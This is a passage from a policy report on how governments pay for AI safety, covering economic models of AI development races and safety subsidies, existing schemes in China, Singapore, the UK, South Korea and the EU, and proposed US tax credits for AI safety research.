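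In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a standard never reduces the provider's investment, and one below the deployers' target changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the 2025 model and to its treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Tsoy's model the provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, so it is paid for saving deployers the cost of meeting the standard. In the 2025 model its share is fixed before it invests, so it gains nothing by contributing to a level that the deployer must reach anyway. Neither model describes well a small agency that pays a published price without negotiating.

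This result matters for payments because a payment with a safety condition can act like a minimum standard. If nearly every deployer accepts a grant that requires a modest level of safety, the provider can rely on them to reach it. To address this, Laufer and colleagues propose setting conditions for both parties. In the same example, a minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the deployer doubles safety and raises each party's payoff from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would prefer this deal, but without a rule neither could trust the other to keep it.

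### Subsidising one developer in a race

None of this covers catastrophic risks, which Tsoy leaves out, or providers competing to build the most capable model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer also suffers a loss. The subsidy lowers the price of computing power, which developers can use however they like.

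The effect of cheaper computing depends largely on the *safety tax*, the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an unsafe one. The model represents it with θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, and a developer with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster doubles its computing for each. Its odds fall to about 6.4 to 1 if θ is 2, but improve to about 10.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5. In this example, when all developers are alike, cheaper computing for everyone makes the race more dangerous if θ is above 1 and safer if it is below 1.

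Subsidising only the most careful developer can backfire. Suppose a careful developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and a reckless one has an 80% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both avoid one is 76%. A subsidy to the careful developer raises its figure to 97%, but its rival, now further behind, cuts corners and drops to 75%, so the overall chance falls to about 73%. A subsidy to the reckless developer might instead give it enough of a lead to slow down and reach 88%, while the careful one, which is less willing to cut corners, slips only to 94%. The overall chance then rises to about 83%. These percentages are invented to illustrate a mechanism that Jensen and colleagues describe.

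Whether to subsidise the more careful developer depends on what "careful" means. If the careful developer would lose more in a disaster, subsidising its rival is often better, especially when the safety tax is low. If the careful developer thinks safety takes more work, subsidising it is better as long as its rival is far more complacent and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two differ only a little, the subsidy often reduces safety.

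A very large subsidy avoids the problem because rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend its subsidised computing on safety. This in effect creates a monopoly, and it works only if the developer values winning rather than having powerful AI as soon as possible. Jensen and colleagues reached all these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, not by proving them.

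They offer little support for cheap computing as a safety policy. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a simple price cut. Governments do subsidise computing without such conditions. Qian and colleagues mention that Beijing's city government committed 100 million yuan a year for companies offering services based on large AI models.

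The backfiring result assumes that developers who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with pairs of participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe option that moved them forward one step and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, as did those whose opponent had just chosen it.

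The evidence for the first of these effects is fairly weak. In an analysis of 338 participants, being ahead significantly reduced unsafe choices only after controlling for each person's first-round choice, and even then the effect depended on the person's previous move. This analysis was not planned in advance, and both preregistered hypotheses failed. The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor of unsafe choices. So a subsidy that tempts one developer into riskier work may matter more than one that puts it ahead.

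### Rewards or punishments?

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in PLOS ONE in 2021) compares rewards for safe developers with punishments for unsafe ones. In its model, a safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances faster. An unsafe developer that suffers a disaster loses all its gains. Developers tend to copy the strategy that earns the most.

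When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers choose safety without any incentive if the risk of disaster is above about 78%. If the risk is below about 33%, the extra speed is worth it, even for the group as a whole. Between the two, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, so only this range needs a policy.

Punishment slows unsafe developers down, and usually works better than rewards in the middle zone. It can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. A reward speeds up safe developers, and helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, if a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed so that another safe developer gains 3, rewarding developers can compete with unsafe ones at risks above about 44%, rather than 78%.

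Harsh punishment discourages fast development even in the low-risk zone, where speed does more good than harm. Rewards don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments once it is clearly dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for starting with payments and moving to penalties as evidence of danger accumulates.

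The model differs from a government subsidy, though, because the developers themselves give the rewards. Those who give them lose out to safe developers who accept rewards without giving any. A government could avoid this free-riding by funding the rewards from taxes. The model also assumes that disasters harm only the developer who took the risk, so it leaves out the harm to other people that justifies a subsidy. Payments to auditors raise a separate incentive problem, and *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) proposes paying auditors unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

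More recent models cast doubt on rewards that make developers faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe, which grows when they advance faster than safety knowledge accumulates. In its illustrative scenario, the laboratories devote 5% of their computing to safety, and racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring all of them to devote 25% would lower the chance to about 54%. A common limit on the share devoted to capability research, with no increase in safety computing, would lower it to about 4%. These numbers depend heavily on the scenario, but they suggest that even a very generous safety subsidy would leave most of the danger in place if it did nothing to limit speed.

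Paying a single laboratory to slow down would not achieve much either. In Gan's model, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls by much less than it would under a rule for every laboratory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is a little more optimistic about what companies might do without payment. In its model of two firms, a leader that gets too far ahead of what safety research can handle can find it profitable to pause until either the research or its rival catches up. But if both firms are already far beyond that point, they race. The model takes the pace of safety research as given. If public money could speed that research up, a government would have a reason to fund researchers outside both the provider and the deployer.

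## Which governments already pay for AI safety checks?

In China, a company can receive a cash reward for getting its AI model through a government safety filing, and a customer can get a refund for buying a model that has completed the filing. Singapore has said it will cover part of the cost of testing, and the UK funds the people who develop the tests. South Korea and the EU have passed laws that include help for smaller firms.

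### China: rewards and refunds for filed models

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a filing from any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company must first assess the security of its service, then send the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials test the model themselves before the CAC adds it to a public list.

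The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment in February 2024, in a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human reviewers must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

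The company can do all this itself or hire an outside assessor, so only the officials' review is sure to be independent of the company. The risks also go well beyond safety in the usual sense. They include discrimination, business misconduct, violations of people's rights and political content such as calls to overthrow the state. Accuracy matters mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice, so a travel agency's chatbot that invents refund terms could probably pass.

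Chongqing, a city of about 32 million people in south-west China, pays 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) to a company whose generative AI model completes the national filing for the first time. The reward is part of a package of 18 measures for the software industry, *Policies for Further Advancing the "Starry Sky" Action Plan*, which the city's Commission of Economy and Information Technology and four other departments issued on 25 December 2025. The package runs until the end of 2027.

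The company gets the money only after it succeeds, so the reward doesn't help it pay for the assessment in advance. Chongqing also pays nothing under this measure for retesting the model after an update. Elsewhere in the package, a software firm whose workforce passes 10,000 for the first time gets 20 million yuan, forty times this reward. Firms that build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) can reclaim 20% of their spending on computing services, up to 1 million yuan a year, with no filing condition.

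Much of the filing reward probably goes to companies that would have filed anyway, since a company has to file to offer a chatbot to the public whether or not Chongqing pays. The reward may have more influence on where a developer sets up, but a developer that chooses Chongqing over another city doesn't increase the total number of filings. The reward also doesn't reach most deployers. A firm that connects an already filed model to its own app, as the travel agency does, only needs to register with the local internet office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

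Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, offers deployers 100 million yuan a year in "model vouchers" under a 2024 policy. The vouchers refund up to 50% of what an organisation spends on using a generative AI model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan a year. Under the zone's *Guide to AI "Model Vouchers" for the First Half of 2026*, the provider must have completed the CAC filing for the model.

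Applicants must operate in the zone, have no major penalties in the past three years and have no ownership ties to the supplier. They submit contracts, invoices, two years of audited accounts and proof of the filing, which they can look up on the CAC's website. Those who use a model over the internet also submit usage records stamped by the supplier. Experts then review the application. The vouchers do not cover hardware or staff, so an organisation cannot claim for the time its own employees spend on safety testing.

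The vouchers work like Arbel's proposed credit for customers, but they give suppliers a far stronger incentive to file, since a supplier without a filing would have to halve its price to compete. The condition also costs the zone almost nothing to enforce, because the regulator has already done the checking.

The pressure to file matters most for suppliers that sell only to businesses. The Interim Measures exempt AI that organisations use without offering it to the public, so the vouchers could bring in some filings from these suppliers that the law alone would not. That is harder to argue for Chongqing's reward. But the filing covers the model, and none of the listed documents shows how the agency's chatbot behaves once it is running. The applicant has to show that its use of AI works well and that others could copy it, which is mostly a test of commercial value.

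Under these rules, an organisation pays first and claims the subsidy later. Claims for spending since the previous August were open from 26 June to 17 July 2026. On 14 July the zone also opened a platform that deducts a subsidy of up to 65% at purchase, which removes most of the paperwork and the wait (Beijing E-Town, 2026). The announcement mentions plans to offer more "compliant model services" but does not state whether all models on the platform need a filing. If they do, the zone could enforce the condition by keeping unfiled models off the platform.

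By 28 February 2026, the CAC had recorded 796 filed services and 481 registered applications, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law requires these filings, and most came before Chongqing's current reward, so the totals do not show that the payments worked. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) reported that the CAC announced more than 700 filed services on 25 December 2025, the day Chongqing issued its package. Only 48 services nationwide completed the process in January and February 2026.

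### Singapore: finding a tester for each deployer

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, have concentrated on bringing deployers and testers together. In a pilot that began in February 2025, they paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms from around the world. The rules, set out in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, required testers to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed the application and to examine the whole application, not only the underlying model. This comes close to the audit that the travel agency would buy.

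IMDA turned the pilot into the ongoing Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025. A deployer applies, meets suitable testers, agrees terms with one and completes the test within three months. By May 2026, testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors, including 17 in the pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). In the newer cases, the testing firm Guardrails AI examined a chatbot that gives junior doctors at Changi General Hospital guidance on diagnosis and medication doses, and the firm AIDX tested a chatbot that offers emotional support to children.

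The sandbox admits only applications that are in use or about to be, and each must add something to what IMDA and the foundation already know about testing. An ordinary travel chatbot might therefore be turned away if a tester has already examined a similar one. In effect, Singapore is paying for knowledge about how to test AI, which other firms can use, more than trying to get every deployer tested. Dividing the 30 tests by the number of firms with chatbots would therefore be a poor measure of take-up.

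Participants must publish a case study of the risks they considered, their methods, the difficulties they met and the effort involved. They do not have to publish the results, which stay between the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks IMDA to receive them and it agrees. Secrecy probably makes firms more willing to take part, but it means the government cannot tell whether a deployer fixed the faults the tester found.

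It is unclear whether Singapore has paid any of the testers' fees. In its 2025 guide for applicants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, IMDA wrote that it was "working towards partial funding" of these fees. The money would go to the deployer, and one condition would be that the tests take place in Singapore. In August 2026, the AI Verify Foundation's website still listed "limited funding to access specialist expertise" among the reasons to join. Neither source gives a rate, budget or number of recipients, and the foundation's account of the 13 newer tests mentions no payments.

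Some deployers may not have needed the money. IMDA's guide warns that testers may want to charge, particularly if they have already done a free test in the pilot or the sandbox. Some testers evidently worked for free, presumably to gain experience and find customers. If a government pays part of the fee in such cases, testers have less reason to work for free, and public money replaces a discount they were willing to give. The subsidy would be more useful for a second test, when the tester expects to be paid.

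Singapore also supports the testers directly. The AI Verify Foundation accredits testing firms for free, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Applicants must show technical skill, sound finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore, and must reapply after 12 months. The first five firms received accreditation in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation covers particular kinds of testing and doesn't certify that the AI systems a firm tests are safe. It does help small deployers that have money for an audit but may not know whom to hire, a problem that vouchers don't solve.

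### The UK: paying for better tests

The UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund pays people who develop checks, not the firms that buy them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the fund in September 2025 in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). "Assurance" is the British term for testing, auditing and other ways of showing that an AI system can be trusted. The fund supports research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI and eight priority sectors in the government's industrial strategy, according to *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies.

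DSIT estimated that 524 companies worked in AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and added £1.01 billion to the economy, but that independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), a summary from the technology industry's trade body, gives reasons for supporting these firms. Buyers find it hard to judge their quality. The firms know less about AI systems than the developers do, and they have little commercial reason to invest in methods for testing the newest models. An earlier government competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge of 2024, awarded more than £500,000 for ways of auditing AI for bias.

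Most of the new fund appears to have gone to one institution. In January 2026, DSIT signed a contract worth £10.5 million before tax with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), covers a new centre that NPL will run from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT chose NPL without a competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative for technical reasons. NPL describes the centre as "a cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund's £11 million, £500,000 is left for other recipients.

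The centre may still help start-ups, as it is supposed to support companies that develop and pilot assurance tools. According to ISMS.online's *Can the UK Create a Multibillion-Pound AI Assurance Sector?*, applications for a first round of funding were expected to open in spring 2026. But in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for the centre's opening event on 10 November, the organisers were still promising to explain "future funding and support opportunities".

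The contract requires at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet these targets even if no more firms bought audits.

Better tests could still help the travel agency by making audits cheaper. If a new tool cut the price from $40,000 to below the $25,000 that an audit is worth to the agency, it would buy one without a subsidy and have the same reason to buy another the next year. If the government instead spent £11 million on vouchers of £12,000 each (about $16,000), it would subsidize about 900 one-off audits. The fund could easily be the better use of the money, but only if the new methods cut prices by nearly two fifths and auditors adopt them.

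A cheaper audit won't attract a firm that sees no value in being audited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) therefore argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the government should also create demand. They propose that the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the UK government, help define the assurance that public bodies need. The UK's accreditation service could then certify the firms able to provide it.

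British buyers currently get less help choosing an auditor than Singaporean buyers do. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026 and has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assurance firms need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Professional certification would come later.

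### South Korea and the EU: help for smaller firms

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the government to support both those who sell checks and those who buy them. Article 30 covers voluntary testing and certification. The Ministry of Science and ICT may support research into testing methods, test equipment and the training of specialists. It may also give smaller companies information, administrative help or money if they want certification. The article does not entitle any company to money, sets no amounts, and leaves the terms of support for smaller companies to a presidential decree.

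Under the same article, companies should try to get certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems used in health care, hiring and lending. Public bodies that want to use such systems must give priority to certified products. Article 35 gives a similar preference to products that have had an impact assessment.

A procurement preference too small to persuade a company by itself can still reduce the grant the company needs. In the earlier example of a $100,000 contract, raising the chance of winning by 5 percentage points would be worth $5,000, so a grant of a little over $10,000 would be enough instead of $15,000.

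The EU mostly subsidises facilities where companies can test AI products. In January 2023, the European Commission and member states began putting more than €220 million, spread over about five years, into four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities for health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and smart cities. A company can test a nearly market-ready product in a realistic setting, such as a hospital or a working farm, and smaller firms can get a discount.

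The facilities help companies find out both whether a product works and whether it is safe, so it is hard to say how much of the €220 million pays for safety. The travel agency's chatbot doesn't fit naturally into any of the four networks.

The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop or test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Small firms can take part for free, apart from exceptional costs. Any participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith is also protected from administrative fines under the Act, though not from claims by people it harms.

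The second benefit is a lower fee for a *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Assessors must take small providers' needs into account and reduce their fees in proportion to the provider's size. But providers of AI for recruitment, credit or education carry out this assessment themselves, so they pay no outside fee. The discount mainly helps companies that need an outside assessor, such as the makers of some biometric systems and many medical devices.

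### What governments have published about results

The table sets out what each scheme offers and what its operators have made public about its use.

| Scheme | Who gets the support | Support | What the recipient must show | Public figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chongqing filing reward | Company with a newly filed model | 500,000 yuan, once | A first filing with the CAC | National filing totals only |
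| Beijing E-Town vouchers | Organisation that uses a filed model | Up to 50% of model costs, maximum 5 million yuan a year | Contract, invoices, accounts, proof of filing | Names of approved applicants, posted on the zone's platform |
| Singapore sandbox | Deployer | Introduction to a tester; part of the fee, if funding is available | An outside test and a published case study | 30 applications tested by May 2026; no figures for payments |
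| UK fund | Mainly a national laboratory, then developers of tests | £11 million in total | Research outputs, projects and events | None yet on grants to companies |
| South Korea, Article 30 | Testing bodies and smaller companies | At the ministry's discretion | Set by decree | No figures for payments |
| EU testing facilities | Companies with products near the market | Discounted testing, from a budget of more than €220 million | Depends on the facility | No figures on what firms did after testing |

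None of these governments appears to have published an evaluation comparing firms that received support with similar firms that did not. Singapore has come closest to a review. The summary of its pilot report describes how hard deployers found it to decide what to test, how rarely ready-made test questions suited their applications and how much they relied on human experts. These lessons are useful to future testers, but the summary does not cover what the tests cost or whether any of the 17 deployers bought another test.

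There are also no published data on what happens after payments end, partly because most of the payments continue. Chongqing's reward runs until the end of 2027 and the NPL contract until March 2030. The 17 deployers in Singapore's pilot are the best group to follow up now, because more than a year has passed since their tests. IMDA would only have to ask them whether they have tested their applications again, and who paid.

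China has the best data for measuring whether payments lead to safety checks that would not have happened otherwise. The CAC's lists give the location and date of each filing, so a researcher could compare filings in Chongqing before and after December 2025 with those in similar places that offer no reward. A rise in Chongqing alone would suggest that the reward had an effect, although it might only have attracted developers from elsewhere. The researcher would also need test results from the models, because more filings would not show that any of the models became safer.

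## How would a tax credit for AI safety work?

A tax credit is subtracted from the tax a company owes, so a company with a tax bill of $1 million and a credit of $250,000 pays $750,000. The company calculates the credit on its own tax return, whereas claimants of Beijing E-Town's model vouchers must first apply to a panel of experts. The tax authority accepts the company's description of its spending and checks only some returns afterwards. The US has subsidised research through such a credit since 1981, and two American proposals would add one for AI safety.

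### The two proposals

ARI's proposal, published in March 2025, would give developers of frontier models a 25% credit for research in eight areas, including alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), protection against attackers, data privacy and the ways people work with AI. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year and publish the findings, except anything unsafe to release. It would also have to keep a public *responsible scaling policy*, a document setting out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

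The scaling policy would cost the largest developers almost nothing. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's Iskandar Haykel lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as already having one. Developers would have to maintain and update the policy, but the credit would not depend on whether they followed it.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, SMU Law Review, 2026) proposes a broader scheme that would offer one tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy secure AI products, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. It argues that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe.

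*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, an earlier version of the proposal by Eyal and Arbel, also included escalating tax penalties. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed that draft, the research credit would apply to spending on alignment research, training staff in secure design, testing systems against attackers, and methods for interpreting how a model reaches its decisions. Customers would get their credit for products that met standards such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Arbel has since suggested updating the criteria every six or twelve months, which would keep them current but leave a customer on a three-year contract unsure whether next year's bill would still qualify.

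*Recapture* means taking back a tax benefit when the recipient breaks a condition. In the draft, a developer whose AI caused a significant safety failure would repay its benefits, and the money would fund independent safety research. If the law covers only the safety credit, a developer that never claimed the credit has nothing to repay, while one that did a lot of safety research has the most to lose. Recapturing the ordinary tax breaks for research would be a far stronger threat, since these saved US companies more than $100 billion in 2021, according to *Bad Breaks*, from Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Either version would give developers a reason to hide failures.

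### Why neither is law

ARI wanted Congress to include its proposed credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Axios reported in March 2025 that the group was about to press Republicans, who had almost no interest in regulating AI and might find an incentive easier to accept. Congress passed the bill that July without the credit.

The debate over AI and taxes has since moved towards taxing AI companies. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) lists the main options under discussion in August 2026: stronger taxes on wealth and corporate profits, new taxes on AI's harms, and public ownership stakes in AI companies. A safety credit was not among them, though some members of Congress want AI-related credits for staff training.

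The closest thing to a forecast is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025), a public question open until January 2029. It is a poor guide to these proposals because it might resolve "no" even if Congress enacted one of them. It resolves "yes" only if a law gives companies a tax incentive for passing an independent security audit of their AI models. ARI's credit requires no audit, and the credit for customers goes to the buyer of a certified product instead of the company that passed the check.

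### What 25% is worth when the base moves

ARI's requirement that safety spending exceed the previous year's could mean that the 25% applies only to the increase, or that it applies to all of the developer's safety spending once the total passes last year's.

If a 25% credit applies only to increases in spending over the previous year, a developer that permanently adds $1 million a year to its safety research earns $250,000 in the first year and nothing after that, because its spending no longer rises. At a discount rate of 10%, the added research costs $11 million in present value, so the credit covers about 2.3% of the cost.

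In general, for a credit rate *c* and a discount rate *r*, the effective rate is

*c* × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)) = *c* × *r* / (1 + *r*).

The first term is the credit earned this year. The amount subtracted is the credit lost next year because this year's spending raises the threshold for earning it. A company that discounted the future at 5% would get a net credit of only 1.2%.

The first US research credit, in 1981, had the same problem. It also had a rate of 25%, and it applied to each company's increase over its average spending in the previous three years. By the same method and at the same 10% discount rate, it was worth about 4.3% of a permanent increase in spending. One of today's versions has a rate of 14% and uses half of the three-year average as the base, so it is worth about 8%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*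 (2026). ARI's base reduces the credit's value by a larger share than either of these, because each extra dollar a company spends raises the next year's base by a full dollar.

Developers' capability research and much of their safety research can already qualify for that 8%, so only the additional credit would shift a budget towards safety. The research director in the earlier example needed a credit of more than $2 million to choose a $10 million safety project over a more profitable one. At 2.3%, a lasting increase of $10 million a year would earn about $230,000 for each $10 million spent.

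Haykel's example suggests that the 25% applies to all safety spending once the threshold is passed. An imaginary developer, Matrix, has $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending, and Haykel applies the 25% to the whole $40 million. Haykel then calls the resulting $10 million the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. Exempting $10 million of income at the 21% corporate rate would save Matrix only $2.1 million, about a fifth of what a $10 million credit would save it. A bill would also have to specify whether the company gets a credit or an exemption.

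The table compares the total credits four imaginary developers would earn over the second and third years under each reading. It treats the $10 million in Haykel's example as a true credit.

| Safety spending in three successive years | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all spending |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million, $12 million, $12 million | $0 | $0 |
| $12 million, $13 million, $13 million | $250,000 | $3.25 million |
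| $14 million, $10 million, $14 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |
| $12 million, $12.1 million, $12.2 million | $50,000 | $6.1 million |

A developer that alternates between spending $10 million and $14 million a year does no more research on average than one that spends a steady $12 million, but it earns a credit every second year while the steady developer never earns one. A company could create this pattern on purpose by paying two years' bills in one.

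Under the second reading, the best strategy is to increase safety spending as slowly as possible. The developer in the last row receives $6.1 million in credits for spending $300,000 more than if it had stayed at $12 million. If it also took on a one-off $10 million safety project in the second year, its credit for that year would rise to about $5.5 million, but it would miss the threshold in the third year and earn nothing. Over the two years, the extra $10 million of safety research would reduce its credits by more than $500,000.

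Haykel writes that the threshold makes the credit reward new investment instead of subsidising existing spending. That is true only under the first reading, and the incentive is then very weak. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), by the US Congress's audit office, shows how a threshold can save money, using the example of a company that would spend $1,000 on research anyway and might add $100. A 20% credit on everything costs the government $220, while a 20% credit on spending above $1,000 costs $20 and gives the same encouragement to spend the extra $100. The saving depends on knowing that the company would have spent $1,000 anyway. One version of the US research credit relied on an estimate based on research spending in the 1980s, and GAO found that a substantial portion of the money went to research that companies would have done regardless.

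A fixed base would become outdated even faster in AI, where budgets change quickly. The base could instead be a share of each developer's total research spending, such as 5%. An extra dollar of safety research would then raise the base by only 5 cents, so a 25% credit would be worth almost 24%, year after year. A developer that moved money from capability research to safety would gain the full 25%. Developers already spending more than 5% on safety would be paid for some work they would have done anyway, and every developer would have a strong incentive to classify as much research as possible as safety work.

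### Companies with no tax to reduce

A company that owes no tax has to wait to use an ordinary credit. In the US, it can apply an unused research credit to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to 20 years, and the credit can cover only about 75% of its tax bill in any one year. A $250,000 credit that a start-up earns today but can't use until its first taxable profit in seven years is worth about $128,000 now, at a discount rate of 10%, and the start-up gets nothing if it closes before then.

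A credit is *refundable* if the government pays the company in cash for any part of the credit that exceeds its tax bill. Haykel suggests either making the credit refundable for developers that operate at a loss or letting them sell it to a profitable company. A start-up that sold a $250,000 credit for $225,000 would have the money sooner, but the public would still pay $250,000, and the buyer would keep the difference. Refunds avoid that waste, but they send cash to companies with no profits and perhaps no other dealings with the tax authority, which makes false claims more tempting and the money harder to recover.

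US law already lets some small companies set their research credit against the Social Security tax they pay as employers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company qualifies if it has receipts of no more than $5 million and had none before the past five years, and it can use up to $500,000 of the credit this way each year. The tax is 6.2% of most wages, so a start-up with a payroll of $3 million owes about $186,000 a year and could use up a $250,000 credit in under a year and a half. An AI safety credit could work the same way, though the limit on receipts would exclude large developers that lose money.

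A public body, such as a city that runs a chatbot for housing applications, never pays corporate income tax, so it gains nothing from carrying a credit forward. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 dealt with this for clean energy by letting cities, states and non-profit organisations receive certain credits as cash payments. Without a similar rule, a safety credit would not help public hospitals, benefits offices and schools, whose AI systems can seriously harm people who have no other provider.

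### Relabelling capability work as safety work

Suppose a developer trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. The model becomes less likely to do something harmful that nobody asked for, and a better product. The developer would have done the work anyway, and could truthfully call it safety research.

A developer could gain more from a tax credit by relabelling existing work as safety work than by starting new research. A developer that spent $20 million on new safety work would earn a $5 million credit. One that moved $20 million of existing work into the safety category would earn the same credit at almost no cost. If the credit applied only to increases in safety spending, relabelling would pay once, and the developer would have to relabel more work the next year to earn anything further. A credit on all safety spending would keep paying as long as the total kept rising.

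ARI's eight categories are broad enough that companies could relabel other work as safety research. One category is research on how people interact with AI, much of which is ordinary product design. A company could relabel this work by recording it under a different heading in its accounts, without the kind of elaborate scheme Arbel considers unlikely.

The draft proposes to verify claims through attestation and audit. Someone would sign a statement that the claimed work meets the definition, accepting the consequences if it doesn't, and an independent party could then check the claim. Narotzki describes the draft as starting with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refining them later, since waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work in the meantime. A summary on Arbel's website adds that developers would have to keep detailed safety documentation, and that the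 IRS could draw on its experience with research claims and on emerging industry benchmarks.

Benchmarks are the weakest part of that plan, since safety scores tend to rise with a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), which compared dozens of models, found that many of these scores also rise with the amount of computing used in training, so a developer could get a better score from a larger training run. Documentation is more promising if the developer has to record the safety problem and the expected result before the work starts, because it is harder to invent a safety purpose later for a project already filed under a different purpose.

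GAO reported extensive disputes between the IRS and companies over what counts as research, even though the law has defined the term for decades. They disagreed about when commercial production starts, which software a company develops for internal use, and what records it needs to support a claim. Some disputes arose because the rules had changed years after the company recorded its spending. GAO concluded that this uncertainty weakens the incentive, since a company cannot count on money that it may have to give back. These disputes don't show how much companies relabel other spending as research, because honest claimants can also disagree with the IRS.

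*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a policy that cut a company's tax rate if its research spending passed a set share of its sales. Tax records showed that companies were reclassifying administrative expenses as research to qualify, and the paper estimated that this relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending. In its simulations, a threshold of this type was more effective than an ordinary credit where relabelling was common. This supports using thresholds, but the Chinese one depended on sales, so companies could not lower it by cutting research spending the year before.

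The Chinese figure might understate the problem for AI. Administrative expenses and research usually involve different staff and invoices, but safety and capability research at an AI developer can involve the same people and computers, which leaves an examiner much less to compare.

ARI's publication requirement offers some protection that does not depend on examiners. Capability research is valuable partly because competitors don't have it, so a developer would lose something by publishing it to claim 25% of its cost. Outside researchers could also judge whether the published work was worth paying for. But a developer could use the exemption for sensitive findings to withhold the most revealing details, and cheap studies of little interest would still qualify unless the Treasury set a quality standard.

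### A credit for a deployer's audit

Both proposals mostly reward research by developers. The travel agency does no AI research, so ARI's credit would give it nothing. The ordinary research credit would not help much either. It excludes work done after a product's commercial production has begun, so it probably would not cover an audit of a chatbot that already answers customers.

The proposed credit for customers would reach deployers, but it would reward them for buying certified models, not for checking their own systems. If the agency spent $20,000 a year on a certified model, a 10% credit would give it $2,000 whether or not anyone had checked its chatbot. The credit would also grow with AI use, so the heaviest users would receive the most, however careful they were.

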